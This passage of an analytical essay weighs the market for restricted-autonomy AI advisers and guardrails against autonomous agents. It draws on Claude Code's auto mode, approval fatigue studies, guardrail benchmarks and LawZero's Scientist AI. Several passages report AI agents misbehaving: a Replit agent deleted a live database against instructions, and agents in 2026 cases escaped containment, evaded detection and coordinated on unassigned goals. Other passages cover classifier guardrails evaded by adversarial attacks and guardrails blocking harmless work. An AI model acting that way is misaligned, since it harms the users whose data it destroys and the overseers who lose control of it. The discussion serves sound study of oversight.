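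Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change partly by noting that users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, and even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they exercise judgement when a decision seems worth their time.

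The settings users had chosen are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skipped permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were bypassing the checks, so for them auto mode meant more supervision.

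Customers on Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode also submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. This figure comes from Anthropic, which profits from heavier use of its product. Anthropic did not assign teams to auto mode at random, so the first to adopt it may have been teams with keen engineers or a lot of routine work, which would have produced more anyway. The figure also counts pull requests regardless of their quality. Still, even a much smaller effect could matter to a buyer. If the true effect were 5%, a company that spends $15 million a year on programmers would give up $750,000 worth of work a year by keeping the prompts.

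The new default also makes later data harder to interpret. Before August, users had to turn autonomy on, so each switch revealed a preference. Now users have to change the settings if they want to approve each action, so high rates of autonomy will partly reflect people who left the default in place.

Larger customers moved more slowly. Auto mode stayed optional on Enterprise plans so that administrators could review it. Anthropic planned to make it the default there within about a month, but in late October it was still promising to email administrators before the change. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For everyday work, though, Claude Code prospered as a product but did not keep its restriction.

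### Other coding tools and consumer agents

Cursor, a rival coding tool, went through a similar change. Its early success came from Tab, a feature that suggests the next few lines of code for the programmer to accept or ignore. InfoQ (2026) reports that in March 2025 Cursor still had 2.5 times as many Tab users as agent users. By April 2026 the company had rebuilt its interface around running several agents in parallel, though users can switch back to the traditional editor. Cursor's founders, Truell and Asif, write in *Meet the new Cursor* that within a year they had gone from editing files by hand to working with agents that write most of their code. They complain that engineers still spend their time micromanaging individual agents, and present the new interface as a remedy.

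Tab is a fair example of restricted-autonomy AI. It was popular, easy to check and already installed when its users began moving to agents. The agent came in the same product, so they could switch without distrusting Tab or finding fault with it.

Sellers also have a financial reason to favour agents. Cursor reports that the most engaged 10% of its users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens, the units of text that models process, over four weeks in 2026. An adviser that waits for a person between steps uses fewer tokens, so a company that charges by usage earns most from the customers who delegate most, and will tend to design for them.

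Evidence on consumer agents is thinner. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its Muse agent in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). That is roughly one adult in thirty. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September for customers on its more expensive plans, and extended them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. The sign-ups show that many people are curious about agents, but not how much autonomy they will grant them. Opening an account is a much weaker commitment than letting an agent spend money, and neither company's announcement includes the number of users who have done that.

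### What people say they want

People appear more cautious about AI autonomy in surveys than in the usage data. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks they did themselves. Workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks. They also rated how much human involvement they wanted, on a scale from none to essential. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the most common choice was the midpoint, an equal partnership between person and AI. Workers generally wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary.

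More recent evidence comes from people who already use agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% would never share their email or other personal information with one, and 56.1% would never grant one administrator rights. But 98.1% were comfortable with an agent that could read files but not change them.

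Only 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time, while 56.1% wanted finer control over what an agent could access and 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what it had done. One respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools so as not to have to watch them. These people want an agent with a smaller range of action. That is a different product from an adviser, and companies that sell agents can supply it.

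People may not be good at setting these limits, however. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some reviewed each action themselves, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either kind of review. They often required the agent to ask for approval, and people then approved most of the actions that went too far.

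Respondents face no consequences for these answers. A programmer can tell a survey that control matters and still switch the prompts off an hour before a deadline. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, with three hours to deliver some work, described reading none of the generated code and shipping it once it passed a test. Purchases and settings are therefore better evidence of what will sell, although they are biased by what vendors offer. If the only options are constant prompts and full autonomy, a user who would have paid for something in between will be counted as choosing autonomy.

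People may be more likely to keep to their stated limits when breaking them takes a deliberate act. They can click "approve" for the fiftieth time without thinking, but they usually have to think before handing over a password or administrator rights. Salerno and colleagues recruited a small sample, largely through professional contacts and online communities, and over half of the respondents were in Sweden and Brazil. Their results therefore suggest where the resistance is, but not how common it is.

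### Limits that firms impose

Some employers have set their own limits on agents. They bear more of the loss than their staff do when an agent makes a mistake. In February 2026 Wired reported that technology companies including Meta were restricting employees' use of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a person's computer and accounts, because of security fears. In March the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed parts of that account, including how far AI was to blame.

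Sellers have reacted to incidents too. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to make no changes. Replit then separated test databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the AI could plan and discuss but not alter anything. This planning mode is restricted-autonomy AI, but Replit added it as an option within the agent, which it kept selling.

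These are individual cases, and press coverage favours dramatic ones, so they cannot show how many firms restrict agents. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from industry, government and universities. It describes uncertainty about agents' reliability, security and trustworthiness as a barrier to adoption. It also describes OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, so the agent was spreading quickly even though some employers kept it off their machines.

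Companies can also use central controls to either restrict or expand autonomy. An administrator can turn Claude Code's auto mode off for a whole organisation, but the health company Garner Health used the same kind of setting to turn it on for all 550 employees. Companies that appear to want restricted AI may often want central control over how much autonomy it has. Both sellers of restricted-autonomy AI and sellers of agents with good administrator controls can meet that demand.

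These limits would affect sales differently. If a firm bans one agent, its employees switch to another agent, turn to an adviser or go back to doing the work by hand. If it requires sign-off, it keeps the agent and adds a reviewer. Only a firm that replaces the agent with a product that cannot act is buying the restriction itself.

### Why approval weakens with use

If people approved actions carefully, a buyer could treat human approval as a safeguard with a known cost. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI systems wears down the abilities people need to supervise them, with effects on different timescales.

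Repeated requests for approval cause approval fatigue within a working day. The user is trying to finish a task while also checking that the AI's actions are safe, and nearly every request turns out to be harmless, so reading each one soon feels pointless. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this worse. In a related bias called anchoring, people who see the AI's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it.

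As a system does more by itself, its operator gets less practice, loses skill over months and years, and is less prepared when the system fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues cite signs of the same problem with coding agents, such as experienced developers who assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code must be correct because it passed its tests. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence on long-term skill loss comes from other kinds of automation, so the size of the effect for agents remains uncertain.

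The short-term effect is easier to measure. Before changing its default, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a practice environment. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

This is a low value of d in the break-even condition. The table applies it to the earlier hypothetical of a $10 review and a $1,000 loss.

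| Reviewer | Share of errors caught (d) | Error rate above which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer in the hypothetical case | 60% | 1.67% |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 5.9% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 20% |

The most tired reviewer would be worth paying for only if the agent got at least one action in five wrong. Few companies would give an agent with that error rate access to their accounts.

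The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects, and approving a destructive command had no consequences for them. Some of the decline over a session may also occur because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up a larger share of the later responses. The experiment also tested only permission prompts, whereas 52.3% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they checked the agent's work once it had finished. Such a check can catch bad code, but it comes too late to prevent the deletion of a database. Even so, 47.7% of those asked about permissions said they read the requests carefully, and it is hard to believe that so many do if only about one in seven testers noticed an obvious threat.

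Fatigue also lowers h, the review cost, because a person who clicks without reading spends two seconds instead of a minute. A buyer who leaves the prompts on therefore tends to get quick review that catches little, while the agent still has to wait for each click. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate points of friction, training in recognising fatigue, rotating reviewers, and practice to maintain their skills. These could all raise d, but they also raise h because they take staff time.

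A better agent makes the reviewer's job even harder. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and its reviewer, who now almost never sees a mistake, catches 20% of errors instead of 60%. The value of review drops from $30 per action to $2. If the reviewer had stayed as alert as before, it would have dropped only to $6. A better model therefore reduces the adviser's advantage in two ways, because there are fewer errors to catch and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

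Human approval also has to compete with Anthropic's guardrail, a classifier that blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and whose performance did not decline over a session. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding a person to the guardrail would have raised the share blocked by only about half a percentage point. Anthropic designed both the guardrail and the comparison, and a classifier will do best on the kinds of danger its makers thought of. The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with attacks devised to defeat it, and it missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements. But a seller of human approval now has to show that a person catches dangerous commands that a guardrail misses, which is much harder than showing that some check is better than none.

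People might do better if sellers asked them fewer, larger questions. The 39% rejection rate for plans is some evidence for this, though users may reject a plan because of taste rather than an error. A product that asked a clerk to approve the month's payment plan, and then enforced it, might keep the clerk more alert than one that asked about each invoice, but it would also be close to being an agent.

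### How fast organisations will hand over work

The current mix of caution and delegation could last for decades or disappear within a few years, depending on what holds delegation back. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

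A rough calculation of what this means for demand assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. The agent fails half of all one-hour tasks when its horizon is one hour, 2.5% when its horizon is 27 hours, and 1.3% after one more doubling. In the hypothetical case with an attentive reviewer, review stops being worth its cost at an error rate of 1.67%, which the agent would reach in a little over two months. The seller of human approval would then lose the one-hour tasks but keep the 27-hour ones, which still fail half the time. Demand for review would move to longer jobs, which take longer to check.

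The trend is weaker where success is hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the same round of tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Error rates stay high in work like this, which favours keeping a person in charge, though professionals may do better working without AI than with an AI adviser if its advice is slow to check.

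Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace at which AI transforms society. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason for slow adoption in high-stakes work. If they are right, a longer time horizon does not bring an equal rise in delegation, because organisations still have to rewrite procedures, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

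The two positions are compatible, since one concerns what models can do and the other what organisations let them do. The Claude Code records support both. In early 2026 the median turn lasted 45 seconds, although METR estimated that the best Claude model then available could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The measures are not directly comparable, since one is the agent's running time and the other a person's, but they fit the view that use lags behind capability. Where organisational change was the obstacle, however, the delay was short. Only six months passed between the February study and the change of default, and Cursor's users moved from suggestions to agents in about a year.

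But software is probably the easiest case. Programmers can undo most mistakes, tests report many errors within seconds, and the people adopting the agents are often the people who build them. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the actions in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Kapoor and colleagues' account is more convincing for a hospital or a bank, where errors are harder to reverse and several departments have to agree before anything changes.

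The METR trend implies a short life for any restricted-autonomy AI product that relies on agents being unreliable at a particular task. Slow organisations would give the seller more time, but only if they buy an AI adviser while they wait, and a hospital whose committee has not yet met may buy nothing in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues do not favour delay for its own sake, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If firms are holding back because they are unsure how reliable agents are, better testing and a few years of good results will remove that doubt, and many of those firms will then buy agents.

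## Markets where less autonomous AI sells without public support

A niche for restricted-autonomy AI can last only if its buyers' reasons for choosing it still hold as agents improve. The break-even condition, h < d·p·λ·L, gives some idea of where to find such buyers.

### When restraint pays for itself

Less autonomous AI can be profitable when errors cost the buyer a lot. In the hypothetical case with a $10 review, raising the loss per error from $1,000 to $100,000 lowers the break-even error rate from 1.67% to 0.0167%. This may give the seller only a little more time. If error rates fell about tenfold a year, as fast as METR's time horizon has been rising, the hundredfold larger loss would keep the adviser in business for only two extra years.

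Less autonomous AI can also make financial sense when human review costs little, either because the reviewer is already present, like a surgeon in an operating theatre, or because they can judge the output at a glance. Cutting the review cost from $10 to 10 cents has the same effect on the threshold as making the loss a hundred times larger.

Finally, the customer may want to make the decision. Let b be what deciding is worth to the customer, whether as a pleasure or as part of a job. Keeping the decision then pays when

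h − b < d·p·λ·L

If b is larger than h, the customer keeps the decision even when the AI never makes a mistake, so this is the only one of the three conditions that doesn't weaken as models improve. For example, a program on an ordinary phone could beat every member of Chess.com, but apart from cheats, members want to choose their own moves. The site sells them computer analysis of their games.

### Medical reference and image reading

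OpenEvidence, an American company founded in 2022, runs an AI service that answers doctors' questions from medical journals. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that two-thirds of US doctors use the service and that the company was recently valued at $15 billion. In July, *Medical AI Startup OpenEvidence Weighs $200 Million Funding Round* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the company had considered raising money at a $20 billion valuation, but would probably not go ahead because the new shares would dilute existing ones.

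These figures are better evidence of use than of profit. The company's newest models are free to US clinicians (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). OpenEvidence earns its money mainly from advertising, and in January 2026 it put its annual revenue at over $100 million. A $15 billion valuation is up to 150 times that revenue, so investors are paying mostly for expected growth.

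Advertising gives the company a reason to keep a person involved. A service that sells doctors' attention to drug makers needs doctors to keep reading its answers, because an agent that ordered treatment by itself would have nobody to show the advertisements to. Cursor, by contrast, earns more when customers delegate.

OpenEvidence leaves decisions to doctors because the law reserves most prescribing to licensed clinicians and because doctors regard deciding on treatment as their job, not out of concern about agentic AI. Most of its rivals also only give advice. In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians in a Stanford-Harvard study had chosen it over all other AI chatbots combined, but this result is little evidence of how it would fare against a system allowed to treat patients.

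Image reading has better evidence of benefit. Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, so a person still read every image. The software also gave the radiologists decision support. *Augmentation or erosion?* brings together the results.

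| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from 105,934 women. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, from 200 readings per 100 women to roughly 112. The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI support was no worse. The trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, so some of the extra cancers detected may never have caused harm.

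A screening service has a financial reason to buy this software because it would save staff time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that many programmes, including Germany's, require two radiologists to read each mammogram, and that screening programmes are short of radiologists. Public bodies often pay for screening, but the software would save staff time at private clinics too.

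However, MASAI compared restricted AI with ordinary practice and had no group in which AI worked alone. AI already works alone in some other areas of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. Among 900 patients, it caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator. So the radiologist's place in breast screening depends partly on medical device rules and clinical caution, and a service that has already cut one of the two readings per mammogram has an obvious reason to consider cutting the other.

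### Driver assistance and robotaxis

Driver assistance steers and brakes while a person supervises, whereas a robotaxi has no driver. Companies were selling both at the start of 2026. Tesla reported about 1.1 million active customers for its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system at the end of 2025. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week and had raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion.

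Tesla sells supervised self-driving software because of technical and legal limits, not because it chose supervision as a lasting safety feature. It has promised for years to remove the need for supervision, is working on an unsupervised version, and began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025.

Mercedes-Benz is a rarer case because its less autonomous product replaced a more autonomous one. Its Drive Pilot system let drivers take their eyes off the road, but only on certain motorways and at limited speeds. In January 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving it out of the revised S-Class because of low demand and high costs. The company turned instead to an assistance system that needs constant supervision but also works on city streets. Drivers seem to have preferred a system that helps on most journeys to one that takes over the driving on only a few.

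That preference may not last once cars can drive themselves almost anywhere. A commuter who spends an hour a day at the wheel, 250 days a year, and values that time at $10 an hour would gain $2,500 worth of time a year by not having to supervise. Tesla's supervised system costs $99 a month, or about $1,200 a year. Some people enjoy driving enough to keep doing it themselves, though probably not in traffic jams.

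The safety argument for a supervisor is weakening too. Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury over 127 million miles, up to September 2025, than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The comparison is Waymo's own, and its cars drive only in places it has prepared for. If the figure is even roughly right, paying a person to watch the road in those places would add little safety.

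### Scientific predictors

Weather and protein models are not autonomous to begin with. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its AI forecasting model operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and its developers have published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

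The nature of weather forecasting limits how much autonomy is useful. An airline, a farmer and a flood agency use the same forecast differently, so a model that both forecast the weather and acted on it would suit few of them. More autonomy would also save no labor in producing the forecast, because no person takes part in that step.

These models are widely used, but they are weak evidence of commercial survival because governments fund ECMWF and the AlphaFold database is free. Isomorphic Labs, the DeepMind spin-off that builds on AlphaFold, raised $600 million in March 2025 and works with Eli Lilly and Novartis to discover drugs. It expects to earn money from the drugs, not from selling predictions.

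Still, agents pose little commercial threat to a good prediction model. An agent that designs drugs needs protein structures just as a chemist does, and may run thousands of predictions where a chemist would run ten.

### Whether the human contribution lasts

A medical adviser or a driver-assistance system has a safety advantage over an autonomous rival only if the person improves the results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Combining the two improved results by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but worsened them by 0.54 where the AI was better.

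Those experiments used AI that is now several generations old, so their averages are out of date. The pattern matters more, because each improvement in AI moves tasks from the group where combining people with AI helps to the group where it hurts.

Later trials in medicine point to the same conclusion. In one trial reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) found that doctors deciding how to manage a patient scored 6.5 percentage points higher with GPT-4. But they did not do measurably better than GPT-4 alone. Both trials used written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts, and that earlier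 work may be where doctors contribute most.

People can also misjudge how much new information the AI is giving them. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* describes an MIT study from November 2026, which found that even a very capable assistant won't improve a person's accuracy if they don't realise it is repeating what they already know. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, sees a shadow on a scan and concludes that cancer is 80% likely. The AI also estimates 80%, based on the same shadow. A radiologist who treats this as independent evidence multiplies the two 4-to-1 odds to get 16 to 1 and becomes 94% sure, although the correct probability is still 80%.

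Relying on the AI may then reduce what the person can contribute. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of doctors who routinely used AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the AI arrived. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so some other change may explain the fall, but a fall that large would matter to a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch growths the AI misses.

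MASAI did better partly because of how it divided the work. The software selected the images that needed more attention, and radiologists examined those more closely. When a doctor and a machine are instead given the same question, the arrangement relies on the doctor knowing when to overrule the machine.

In computer-assisted chess, people kept improving on the computer's play for perhaps ten or fifteen years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov promoted this form of chess the following year. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an open tournament against teams that included grandmasters, and Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers could beat both stronger computers and stronger players. The advantage of adding a person faded as the programs improved, by around 2007 according to Branwen. In correspondence chess,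 where players may use computers, nearly all games in recent world championship finals have been draws, which leaves people little room to add anything. The human contribution may last longer in medicine, where computers lack access to more of the information than they do in chess.

### Companies founded for collaboration

Some investors have backed companies that set out to build AI for working with people. Humans&, whose founders include former researchers from Anthropic, xAI and Google, raised $480 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4.48 billion. It planned to build software to help people collaborate with one another, but had no product on sale at the time.

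Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in 2025, said it wanted to build systems that work with people instead of focusing only on full autonomy. It raised $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion. Its first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025 and lets developers adapt existing models to their own purposes, which can include training either advisers or agents.

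These companies raised a great deal of money by promising collaboration, but neither the fundraising nor Tinker's sales show that customers will pay for less autonomy.

### How Scientist AI works

Developers can also sell a non-agentic system to people who already run agents. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, plans to sell Scientist AI this way first. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system would turn raw text into a decision to allow or block an action.

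The Scientist AI method starts by rewriting the training data, a process called contextualisation. Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people have written, and may pick up human motives along with the facts. Scientist AI's data would label every record as either a fact or an act of communication. Direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as something a particular source said. For example, a claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would be recorded as a statement from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ in 2025, and the system would estimate whether it is true. Similarly, an email announcing a supplier's new bank details would be evidence that somebody sent it, and the system would compare the likelihood of a real change of bank with that of fraud.

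A predictor then learns to estimate how likely a statement y is, given a context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach by updating initial beliefs P₀ on the data D:

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

The predictor can output an answer immediately, or it can use a second component that generates intermediate statements, like the steps of an argument, and then average over them.

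Bengio and colleagues call the predictor disinterested because its training does not reward it for what happens after it answers. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because customers respond by withdrawing their money. A developer who rewarded accurate forecasts after the event would be rewarding the predictor for causing the failure. Scientist AI would instead train only on a fixed set of data. Its developers could not choose between two versions based on how things turned out for users. They could add those outcomes to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running scheme harder to carry out.

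The guardrail is a separate layer of code. It asks the predictor for the probability of a specified harm H if an output or action goes ahead, and again if it doesn't. It then compares the two on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and blocks the action if

logit P(H | go ahead) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α

The operator chooses the threshold α. With α at 0.5, the guardrail blocks an action that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, which scores 0.69. It allows an action that raises the chance from 10% to 12%, which scores 0.2, although this adds twenty times as much risk in absolute terms. A company that cares about expected losses would want to block the second action and allow the first, so it would have to adjust the threshold to the situation.

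Small permitted risks can also add up. If ten actions each add 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, together they multiply the odds by about 2.7. The paper sets a separate limit on total risk but leaves the link between that limit and the threshold for each action to later designs.

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would exceed the total limit even with the guardrail in place:

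probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar prediction errors, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. In their example, a chatbot could do severe harm only if the guardrail made 10,000 particular mistakes. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of all of them happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

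The theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent, since real ones rarely are, but its bound therefore depends on two quantities that nobody can calculate directly in practice. The argument for a small R is plausible for elaborate plots but does not apply to a disaster that takes only one mistake. The theorem also does not cover misuse or honest errors, which would both worry an ordinary customer. The paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but does not give a finished method for doing it.

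### Whether a non-agentic system can compete

Bengio and colleagues argue that a whole system can run experiments, look things up and use tools while its predictor stays non-agentic. This is their reply to the objection that rivals will overtake any AI that can't do these things. Ordinary code or a person takes the actions, under explicit rules that others can audit. The predictor can use search results to answer the current question, provided that the results are contextualised and that training never rewards the predictor for steering the world through its searches.

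This is a reasonable answer to the claim that a non-agentic system can't gather information, but it doesn't show that the system would do so as well or as cheaply as an agent. Developers improve agents by training them on the results of their own actions, and the design rules out this method for the predictor. Starting from an existing language model would save much of the cost of training, but the predictor can't do that either. As a general product, Scientist AI would therefore have to match its rivals without two of the methods that made them good.

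A guardrail only has to recognise harmful actions well enough to justify its price, which is easier than writing better software than Claude or planning a better payment run than Gemini.

### Selling restraint to the users of agents

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Scientist AI will first be used to block harmful actions by systems such as Claude and Gemini, and that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), LawZero's managers describe several possibilities, including partnerships with AI companies such as Cohere and perhaps, eventually, a complete alternative to ChatGPT. LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to reach 100 within a year, with philanthropic money and possibly government support.

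An adviser is a substitute for an agent, so it loses a sale whenever a customer hands a task to an agent instead. A guardrail is a complement because it could check every task an agent is given. Suppose firms process 100 million invoices a year, and an adviser earns 5 cents on each invoice handled by people while a guardrail earns 1 cent on each invoice handled by agents.

| Share of invoices handled by agents | Adviser's revenue | Guardrail's revenue |
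|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.5 million | $0.1 million |
| 50% | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 90% | $0.5 million | $0.9 million |

The guardrail ends up ahead even at a fifth of the price. Its market could grow further if cheap agents lead firms to automate work they would not otherwise have done. But better agents make fewer mistakes, so each check is worth less. If the number of actions rises tenfold while the error rate falls by 90%, the number of mistakes to catch stays the same.

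Recent incidents should help sales of less autonomous AI. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio cites 2026 cases in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated on goals nobody had given them. A firm that reads about them may want someone other than an agent's maker to check it.

Non-agentic AI that sells as a guardrail survives as part of an agentic system, which is an awkward success for people who want fewer agents in the world. A good guardrail makes agents safer to use, so firms will use more of them.

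### What could defeat the strategy

Agent makers can supply their own guardrails, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, and include them in the price. If an agent makes errors in 1% of its actions and each error costs the buyer $1,000, the expected loss is $10 per action. An outside guardrail that catches half of the errors saves $5 per action. If the maker's own guardrail already blocks 89% of the errors, the expected loss falls to $1.10, and an outside guardrail that catches half of the remaining errors saves only 55 cents.

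The outside seller's best argument is that an independent predictor, trained differently, might catch errors that the agent and its maker's guardrail both miss. Nobody has yet shown that Scientist AI catches such errors. The seller also needs to see each action before it takes effect, and the agent's maker often controls that access.

Simple rules are another rival. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested guardrails written as fixed rules, such as a program that refuses any payment over a set limit. Agents broke enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks without these guardrails. Adding them made such violations impossible and left the agents at least as useful as before. An invoice department could use such a rule to block payments to unregistered accounts at almost no cost. A predictor would be worth its fee only if it predicted harms that nobody had thought to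 write a rule for.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested a design close to LawZero's, in which a model predicts the consequences of each action and the system blocks the risky ones. These predictions take time and computing power. The average number of tokens per task rose 6.3 times on office-style digital tasks, from about 135,000 to 850,000, and 3.2 times on simulated household tasks. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, the extra cost on a digital task is $1.43. If errors cost $1,000 each and the guardrail caught half of them, it would pay for itself at error rates above 0.29%, about a sixth of the break-even rate for a $10 human review.

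So even an expensive guardrail can be cheap compared with a clerk. Guardrails are harder to sell where the harm falls on outsiders. In the earlier $1 trillion example, catching 60% of the errors was worth only 60 cents per action to the company, so it would buy a guardrail that costs 10 cents per action but not one that costs $1.43.

The benefits in Zhao and colleagues' tests were also uneven. Blocking improved compliance with safety rules on digital tasks for all four models, in one case from 72.5 to 78.3 points out of 100, but three completed less of their work. On household tasks, only one model finished more tasks with confirmed safety. Some gains persisted even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, which suggests that the interruption itself caused part of the improvement. Predictions also got worse further ahead, where a guardrail against slow-building harm would need them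 most. The predictors were ordinary language models, usually the same model as the agent, so these results are a reason for caution about the general approach but do not test Scientist AI.

Other guardrails have had trouble telling good actions from bad. *OSGuard* (2026) tested a 2025 Claude model as a guardrail for agents that operate a computer. The model had to classify each action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and it was right for only 60.2% of them. In *AgentGuard* (2026), guardrails caused a coding agent to leave some harmless work undone in 55 of 300 runs. If an invoice agent had the same rate and each case took $5 of a clerk's time to sort out, false alarms would cost an average of 92 cents per run.

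LawZero's co-president, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, the staff would open champagne. LawZero would then have failed commercially but succeeded by its own standard. It could also lose sales to guardrails that look as good as its own but aren't, since buyers can't easily tell the difference.

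## Regulation that forbids or burdens the autonomous alternative

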